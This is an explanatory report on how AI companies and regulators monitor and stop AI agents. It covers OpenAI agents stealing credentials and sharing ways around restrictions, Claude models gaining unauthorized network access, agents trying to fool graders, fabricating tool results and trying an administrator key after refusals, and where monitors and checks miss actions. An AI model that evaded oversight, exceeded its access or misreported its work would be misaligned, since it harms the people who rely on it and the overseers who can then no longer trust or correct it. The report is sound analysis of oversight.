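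The rule could have prevented the theft only if the alarm had come while the agents were still preparing, because the last steps took just 29 minutes. On July 11, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 4:35 a.m. UTC, and by 5:04 the company's confidential access credentials were on the agents' message board. An alert and a review that each used their full 30 minutes would have taken an hour.

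Even when a monitor flags an agent quickly, the agent may keep running for hours. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to another OpenAI case, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so the delay did not necessarily break it.

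OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this covers.

In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. It required monitoring of its stronger Astra models whenever they used tools, for any purpose.

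METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, later examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. It estimated that about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found weaknesses in the monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed them.

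The Next Web reported that outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, found that agents had been using a public wiki for two months to share ways around restrictions.

### Anthropic's automatic blocking

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside testing company had left the internet connection open by mistake.

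Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built to detect when a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting internet access. If the classifier detects any of these, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic uses a similar classifier in higher-risk reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It had to change the design because a model that loses its reward when blocked may learn to avoid detection while it continues to misbehave.

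For most other work by its internal agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, in which automated systems review records of what the agents did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this monitoring separately from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Offline review can't prevent a single fast action, but it can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single tool call. It may also help staff stop an agent whose harmful plan takes days.

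Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterward. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that this could leave a problem undiscovered for months. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's reasoning and actions, and found the three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

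### How much the monitoring catches

Anthropic has tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reported that over 10 trials, the monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks every time and failed to catch 20 in any trial. It caught the other 12 in some trials but not all.

Axios also gave the overall result as 50 percent, which is the share of attacks caught at least once. A real attack may get only one check, so the average result of a single trial is more useful. If each trial covered all 40 attacks, there were 400 chances to catch one. The 8 reliable cases account for 80 catches, and each of the 12 inconsistent ones for between 1 and 9. The average is therefore

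- **At least:** (80 + 12) ÷ 400 = 23 percent
- **At most:** (80 + 108) ÷ 400 = 47 percent

These percentages show that an agent attempting a similar attack would usually get past a single check. They don't measure how often monitoring would catch a typical mistake, because the attacks were designed as a test.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence that the monitor works if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. It recommends that companies test with simulated attacks and separately publish how many attacks the monitor sends to human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. If the monitor sends 90 percent of the attacks and the reviewers escalate 80 percent of those, the company acts on only 72 percent.

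In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", partly because of the recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In October, METR published its assessment of that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence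 suggested.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's reasoning, but they did not test the monitoring for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If METR is right, the "low" rating may not last. More capable models could do more damage with the same monitoring.

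### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a much better monitor would have trouble with the number of actions it has to check. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. In a day it produces

- **Real alarms:** 10 × 0.9 = 9
- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000
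- **Share of alarms that are real:** 9 ÷ 1,009 = about 0.9 percent

The monitor correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless actions, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is for a harmful action. Harmless actions are so much more common that the 0.1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful actions it catches.

Staff would receive an alarm every 86 seconds on average. If one person spent 30 minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews would take about 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At three minutes each, the reviews would still take about 50 hours a day.

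If staff must pause an agent whenever they are unsure, false alarms will cause some unneeded stops. If 5 percent of the false alarms were still unresolved after 30 minutes, reviewers would halt legitimate work about 50 times a day. An automatic shutdown triggered by the same alarms would halt it about 1,000 times a day.

Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously, since someone who dismissed every one without looking would be right 99 percent of the time. Anthropic has had a related problem with the tasks it uses to train models. Its automated checks flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It did not say whether the volume caused the wrong dismissals, but it has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

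A second check can make the workload manageable. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the real alarms and discards 99 percent of the false ones. Staff would then receive about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones a day, few enough to investigate each properly, but the company would miss about one more harmful action a day. OpenAI's staged system takes this approach. It sends only suspicious activity to its more powerful investigators and pages staff urgently only about the most serious cases.

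After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic looked for more by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent. A second scan of the flagged transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first scan checked for internet access, which is often harmless, so most of its 9.2 million results were not false accusations of misconduct. Anthropic used Claude to review them instead of a person, who would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work, at one minute each.

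### Monitors from the agent's own developer

Using Claude to monitor Claude for misconduct is fast, but models from one family are trained on similar data with similar methods and may make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation. The company thinks they may have explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems. A monitor with the same tendency might accept that explanation.

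Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second monitor. Suppose an agent takes ten harmful actions a day and two monitors each miss 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action about once every ten days. If they always miss the same actions, they miss about one a day, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed.

More worryingly, a model might deliberately ignore misconduct by another copy of itself. The recent incidents offer little evidence of this. Rein writes that current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to alter their outputs to fool automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors use. Rein argues that companies should protect those records as carefully as other critical security systems, because later models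 may be better at tampering with them.

The company's interests can also affect how its staff respond. Pausing an agent delays research that the company is paying for, and the people who decide whether an alarm is false work for that company. OpenAI has shown it will accept some delay. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. But it did so after a public failure. Stopping an important project over an ambiguous alarm that nobody outside the company knows about would be harder, and the pause doesn't show whether staff would do it.

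The usual objection to an outside monitor is that it would not have enough access or speed. The first stage of OpenAI's system checks the model's internal activity at every token. Sending that data to another company could expose valuable secrets and give thieves another target. Outside reviews are also far too slow to stop an agent. METR reviewed the models Anthropic had in July and published its two reviews on October 20 and November 5.

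Companies can choose to grant more access. Anthropic gave METR extensive nonpublic data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in November 2026. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

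The speed problem may also be solvable, because it depends on where the monitoring software runs. An outside developer's monitor could run inside the AI company's own data center, where it could use the same data as an internal monitor without sending all of it elsewhere. The company would still have to trust the developer's code, and someone would have to decide whether the developer could stop an agent without the company's permission.

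In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that the evaluator METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that any authority it has depends on Anthropic's consent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

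The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But outsiders don't need the power to stop an agent to test a monitor. They could run simulated attacks and publish how many the monitor caught, how many the reviewers escalated and how long both took. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted some outside assessment by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from their internal agents.

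## Checking an agent's actions before they run

Most of the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own agents reacts after an agent has acted. A check that can block a tool call before it runs is closer to positive train control. It can apply fixed rules or use a second AI model (a classifier) that labels the call as acceptable or not.

### One rule, step by step

Suppose a company forbids its agents to delete production data, meaning data that a live service uses, unless a backup of that data passed verification within the past hour. A monitor enforcing this rule needs a list of the production databases and, for each one, the time of the last successful verification. It allows a deletion from database *d* at time *t* if

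*d* is not on the production list, or *t* − last verification of *d* ≤ 60 minutes

In this log, *orders* and *customers* are production databases and *scratch* is not.

| Time | Tool call | Outcome | Last verification in the monitor's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Verify backup of *orders* | Passed | *orders* 10:02 |
| 10:20 | Verify backup of *customers* | Failed | *orders* 10:02, *customers* none |
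| 10:30 | Delete *scratch* | Allowed, not production data | No change |
| 10:41 | Delete old rows from *orders* | Allowed, verified 39 minutes ago | No change |
| 10:50 | Delete old rows from *customers* | **Blocked**, no verified backup | No change |
| 11:15 | Delete more rows from *orders* | **Blocked**, verified 73 minutes ago | No change |
| 11:19 | Verify backup of *orders* | Passed | *orders* 11:19, *customers* none |
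| 11:20 | Delete more rows from *orders* | Allowed, verified 1 minute ago | No change |

The monitor updates its state only when the verification tool reports success, because agents sometimes report work they have not done. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents and found that they reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. The models were older, and much of the problem came from test software that accepted a final answer before running the tool.

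The monitor also needs a separate entry for each database. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested a similar rule under which an agent could send a report about an incident only after someone approved it. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's data, the monitor let through a report about one incident based on an approval for another.

The 11:15 block is temporary. Ferrando points out that a monitor could instead treat the blocked attempt as a permanent violation and reject every later action, even though the data is still intact.

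The rule also has a gap because it limits the time since the last verification but not the age of the backup. A month-old backup that passed verification ten minutes ago would satisfy it.

### Soteria's fixed rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules of this kind. One of its airline rules requires an agent to confirm, before canceling a reservation, that the passenger has not flown any part of it. If the agent tries to cancel first, the monitor searches the log of completed calls, finds no such confirmation, and blocks the cancellation. It returns the reason, so the agent can run the missing check and try again.

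An AI model drafted the rules from written policies and tool descriptions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. This took a few hours for each of three sets of test tasks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 rules.

A block can leave an agent stuck, so Soteria also makes the agent write a plan before it starts. Software tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can go back to the plan to look for another route.

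The researchers ran 207 tasks with each of four AI models. Soteria allowed no violations with the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed without a violation, no safeguards | Completed without a violation, Soteria | Cost per task, no safeguards | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail service | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
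| Files, documents and command line | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored the agents with the same rules that the monitor enforced. A harmful action that no rule covered would not have counted as a violation. In one run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. Soteria's cancellation rule alone would not have prevented this, because it accepts any business-class reservation.

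The completion rates are more informative because they are based on the test's own scoring of whether the agent finished the task, but they don't measure how often the monitor blocked a harmless call. Opus finished 30.2 percent of the file and document tasks without safeguards, counting runs with violations, and 18.6 percent with Soteria. Some of that difference could be useful work that the rules prevented.

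Planning caused most of the added expense and delay. On the airline tasks, it typically took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per exchange with the user, depending on the model, and occasionally about 8 seconds. Checking a call against fixed rules is much faster. Ferrando found that one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight added about 0.9 milliseconds, although those monitors did almost no computation.

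Fixed rules help only if the monitor has accurate information. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) found that a blocking check raised a large model's success on airline tasks from 39 to 54 percent. The check made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the airline's policy. In another test, the check had to judge from ordinary text whether it was time to act, and its mistakes made the smaller model perform worse than with no check.

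### Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because reading changes nothing and users can undo the edits. Most other calls, including system commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the call, leaning toward blocking. If it chooses to block, it examines the call again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

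| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it lets through some dangerous calls that the quick answer would have stopped. The 17 percent figure is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

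In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent until a person steps in. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 false blocks. It could reach three in a row much sooner if it keeps retrying an action that the classifier misjudges every time.

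Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous requests, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers became less careful with practice, rejecting only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

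The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is a good reason not to rely on someone to approve hundreds of requests.

The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with simulated misconduct. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it was protecting. Anthropic says the classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens per tool call" and stopped charging those subscribers for them.

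### When the request leaves the limit unstated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The 128 tasks included canceling jobs and deleting files, and many requests didn't make clear which ones. The three classifiers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the test permitted and blocked 10 to 37 percent of the permitted actions.

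These rates differ so much from Anthropic's mainly because the test was deliberately ambiguous. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls, so the classifiers had no direct evidence of it.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the limit to each request, for example that the agent could delete only a certain user's files. The classifiers judged the same actions again.

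| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the limit also helped the agents. When the researchers repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, the agents did not attempt a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs. But the researchers had taken these sentences from the answer key, and a company would have to work out its own limits.

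Using a stronger model as the classifier did not reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many forbidden actions as before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give a final judgment and the software treated each refusal as a block.

Classifiers can also be inconsistent. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Codex's classifier sometimes approved an action after correctly finding that the user had not authorized it, usually because it rated the possible damage as small. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, and it doesn't allow a prohibited action because it is convenient.

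Another trade-off concerns what the classifier can read. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. But a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is, which may appear only in an earlier result. With the limits stated, Yang and colleagues found that letting models read those results reduced missed job cancellations from 60 to 4 percent. A fixed rule can check one field, such as the job's owner, without being exposed to instructions elsewhere in the text.

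A company can therefore use fixed rules for the few irreversible actions it can define precisely, and a classifier for the many it can't list in advance. Anthropic has partly done this by defining a category of calls that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. But a model still has to decide whether a call belongs in that category.

### Rules that a halting monitor cannot enforce

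Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. Any such rule must meet three conditions:

- the monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs;
- once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it;
- every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

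Computer scientists call rules like this safety properties. The backup rule is one, because deleting the rows at 11:15 would have broken it immediately, whatever the agent did next.

Schneider showed that halting monitors can't enforce every safety property, although people sometimes summarize the result as saying that they can enforce exactly the safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a service is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. A monitor can't enforce it, because it can't stop time and halting the program would only make people wait longer.

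The result does not cover some harms, such as when an agent takes a customer's payment and never provides the service. At every step, the agent could still provide it later, so an override has no definite point at which to intervene. Halting the agent after the payment would guarantee that it never provides the service.

To prevent this, the monitor would need to act itself, for example by issuing a refund, as well as halt the agent. Soteria partly addresses the problem by checking before the work starts that the plan includes any required follow-up, but it can't force the agent to carry out the plan.

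### How many actions a check receives

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, tested whether real products do.

They identified 15 ways an agent's action can take effect. For example, an agent may call a tool over a network, or start a background process that keeps running after the call that started it has finished. They also identified eight arrangements for checking actions, ranging from no check to a check in the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls access to files and networks.

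The researchers then ran the same 15 actions under each arrangement. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. The test software replayed the actions from a script, so no AI model could behave differently between runs. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each check's log.

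| Where the check was | Actions it checked | Actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software, plus a gateway (a server that relays tool calls) | All 7 tool calls | All 8 other actions |
| In the kernel | 7 of the 8 other actions | All 7 tool calls and 1 network message |

A gateway alone checked only tool calls sent over the network and missed calls to tools on the agent's own machine. Blocking other outgoing connections stopped two more actions without checking them against any rule.

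Combining the two arrangements in the table should cover 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not test this. The kernel check can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call caused it or why.

The researchers chose the 15 actions, so the result does not show that checks miss half of what agents normally do. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the researchers worked out the results for the other paths from the designs. They also measured whether a check received an action, not whether it made the right decision. But a company that counts only the calls in its gateway's log cannot detect actions that bypassed the gateway.

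### Protocols, gateways and stop commands

A company may run agents from several suppliers, each with its own software for calling tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format, and some delegate work to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Microsoft and many other developers make gateways. Companies can write rules in several policy languages, including Rego, Cedar and CEL, so a rule for one gateway may need rewriting for another.

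Ferrando built software that translates events from MCP, A2A and LangGraph, a popular program for building agents, into one format. In a test, approvals happened in LangGraph and the agent sent reports through MCP. With events from both, the monitors blocked all six forbidden reports and allowed both permitted ones. When the approval monitor received only the MCP events, it had no record of the approvals, so the system blocked the permitted reports too. Poor interoperability can therefore cause a system to block permitted actions as well as miss violations.

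The protocols only partly cover stopping. MCP has a message for canceling a request in progress, and A2A has one for canceling a delegated task, but the receiver may be unable to comply with either, for example because the work has already finished. Ferrando notes that a monitor can block a message to a remote agent but can't control what happens inside that agent. The policy languages specify which actions to allow and have no command for stopping an agent that is already running.

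Logging is also incomplete. The 2025 versions of MCP let tools send log messages, and A2A reports the status of tasks. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has been developing common names for model and tool calls, but it has no stop command. Products that check agents' actions still keep logs in their own formats, and Toyoda and colleagues had to translate one gateway's log before comparing it with the others.

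None of these protocols or languages defines a single command that stops an agent, the agents it has delegated work to, and every process it has started. A company that wants one has to build it from separate parts.

### Stopping halfway through a migration

Stopping an agent can do harm even when the monitor is right. Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one after copying it. After six million records have moved, the backup passes its one-hour limit and the monitor blocks the next deletion. If the agent stops there, neither database has all the records, and a service that uses only one of them will fail for some customers.

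Claude Code can stop partway in two ways. When it runs without a user interface, the process ends once the agent reaches the limit on blocked calls. In a scheduled run on Anthropic's servers, the agent waits until someone answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Waiting makes the work easier to resume, but the records stay divided in the meantime.

Doing the migration in stages avoids most of the danger:

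| Stage | What remains if the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Copy all records and leave the old database unchanged | The old database is complete and in use |
| Compare the two databases | The old database is still in use |
| Switch the service to the new database | One complete database is in use, if the switch happens in a single step |
| Delete the old database days later | The new database is complete and in use |

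The company also has to copy any changes customers make during the move. This method needs storage for two full databases, but the agent deletes nothing until the end. The monitor can then apply the backup rule once, before the final deletion, instead of interrupting thousands of small deletions.

Rollback, which means undoing unfinished work, is another remedy. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This works well within one database, but it can't recall an email or a payment that the agent has already sent. The company has to correct those afterward, for example with a refund, and some harm may happen before then. Restoring a backup also has a drawback, because it erases any orders customers have placed since the backup.

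Withdrawing the agent's credentials can stop actions that never reach a tool-call check, including those of background processes, but the company has to find every credential the agent could use. In a test described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent was refused seven times when it tried to clear a calendar lock through a forbidden operation. It tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's key from a backup file, but the check blocked the operation whichever credential the agent used.

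Suddenly withdrawing an agent's permissions can also interrupt a migration and prevent the agent from cleaning up. It is safer to let the current batch finish if it is harmless, then remove the agent's permission to change data and close its open connections, which may otherwise keep working. A separate recovery program, with credentials that the agent can't use, can then complete or undo the migration.

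## The European Union's stop requirement for AI systems

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act will require a way to stop AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The stop has to avoid dangerous results, such as leaving customers' records split between two databases when an agent is interrupted halfway through a migration.

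The article also requires companies to design the system so that those people can

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may trust its output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore or reverse what it produces.

All of these requirements, including the stop function, apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

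The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a stop button is of little use to an employee who needs a manager's permission to press it.

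### Which systems need a stop function

The high-risk category has two main groups. The first covers AI used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system in one of these fields can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider has to document that judgment. The second group covers AI in products such as medical devices, where the AI performs a safety function or could endanger people if it failed, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

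The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based mainly on their intended purpose, so a general-purpose agent is not automatically high-risk. Article 14 probably would not cover an agent that frees up space on a company's servers, even though the agent might delete the company's orders. The article would generally cover an agent sold for screening job applicants, even if both agents used the same AI model. If a customer turns a general-purpose agent into a tool for screening applicants, the Act can treat the customer as the provider. The customer would then be responsible for the stop function of an agent that another company built.

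Article 14 also would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A hacking test is not one of the listed uses, and the Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market.

### The postponement to December 2027

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but gave companies more time to meet its rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed those rules.

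| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment systems needed to apply the law. A company that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date could significantly raise companies' costs. The regulation does not separate the effects of the two causes.

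The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again. Lawmakers called on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but only in the regulation's introductory text, which is not binding.

Some products will have more time to comply. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without adding a stop function. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design. Many AI products change often, so their exemptions may be short. But the rule also gives companies a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would make a system safer.

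The postponement also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the separate machinery law, which must apply by August 2, 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing product law gives equal or better protection.

### What Article 14 leaves open

Suppose a city uses an agent to decide applications for housing benefits, one every two seconds. The agent starts misreading applicants' incomes, and a caseworker takes five minutes to notice and press the stop button. By then the agent has made 150 decisions. If the button works within a second, the agent makes at most one more. If the agent finishes a batch of 100 before stopping, it could make up to 100 more.

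Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time. A single limit for hiring software and medical devices would make little sense, but a standard could set one for each kind of system. In the city's case, a faster stop button would prevent up to 100 wrong decisions, but the caseworker would have to notice the problem sooner to prevent any of the first 150.

The article doesn't specify how to test the stop function either. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures they define in advance, so a provider could test the function by pressing the stop button while the agent is idle. It would be more useful to press it while the agent is running several tool calls and background processes, then check whether any of them continue.

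A stop function may also have to reach another supplier's software. The city's agent might send each application to a fraud-checking agent from a different company, which could keep working after the first agent stops. Article 14 has no specific rule for this, but the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the technical access it needs to comply. Such an agreement could include a way to pass on a stop command. The common protocols for agents have no single command that stops everything, so the companies would have to build one. It is also less clear who would be responsible if the city bought the two systems separately and connected them itself.

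Article 14 does not define "safe state", its least certain term. When the caseworker stops the agent, it may have already rejected 60 applications and sent letters to 40 of those applicants. Halting the agent would prevent new decisions, but people could still lose their benefits because of the old ones. A more protective stop would also suspend the rejections until someone had checked them. The article's stated aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights supports the more protective reading, but a provider could reasonably argue that reversing decisions is a separate task.

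Stopping some products is dangerous. For example, a patient may be safer if an AI-controlled drug pump returns to a preset dose than if it stops delivering the drug.

### Stops that depend on a person

A person has to trigger the stop function in Article 14. The article allows a provider to add an automatic stop but does not specifically require one.

A person can recognize harm that nobody thought to write a rule about. The caseworker might notice that the agent is rejecting everyone paid by a particular employer, even though each decision looks normal by itself. An automatic stop is better at preventing fast, well-defined harm, such as a payment above a set limit.

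People are also poor at watching for rare dangers over long periods. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, human testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic classifier did. Article 14 addresses the risk that people will rely too much on AI, but only by requiring a design that helps them stay aware of it. That awareness may not help much when someone has to review hundreds of ordinary decisions for every bad one.

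The article has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. An organization may not act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The safeguard doesn't depend on someone noticing an error in time, because the default is to do nothing. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In those fields, a mistaken identification can lead to arrest or removal from a country.

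### Whether to legislate before standards exist

One argument for setting legal requirements first is that they force companies and standards bodies to start work they might otherwise put off. Supporters of an American bill that would require shutdown controls make related arguments in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question". Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argued that developers able to shut down their agents would release them faster and win more customers.

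Beall's argument is more convincing as an answer to worries about cost than as a reason for a law. If reliable controls attract customers, companies already have a motive to build them. The case for a legal duty is stronger where outsiders would suffer the harm, since customers may not pay to protect them.

The consumer group Public Knowledge also wants binding rules, not voluntary ones, for models during development, before deployment and in use. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes the group's analysis.

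Critics of legislating first worry about requirements that nobody knows how to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that two of the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist, so lawmakers would need to put the steps in the right order.

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, objects to writing detailed rules into law because AI changes too quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favored competing independent verifiers who are accountable for results. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the market for private safety assessments in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would take years to set up.

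Europe's experience supports both sides. The AI Act gave standards bodies a date to work toward, but the standards were late and lawmakers moved the date. Without an agreed test, providers can also comply in name only. A provider could add a button that closes an agent's window while its background processes keep running, and claim to have a stop function.

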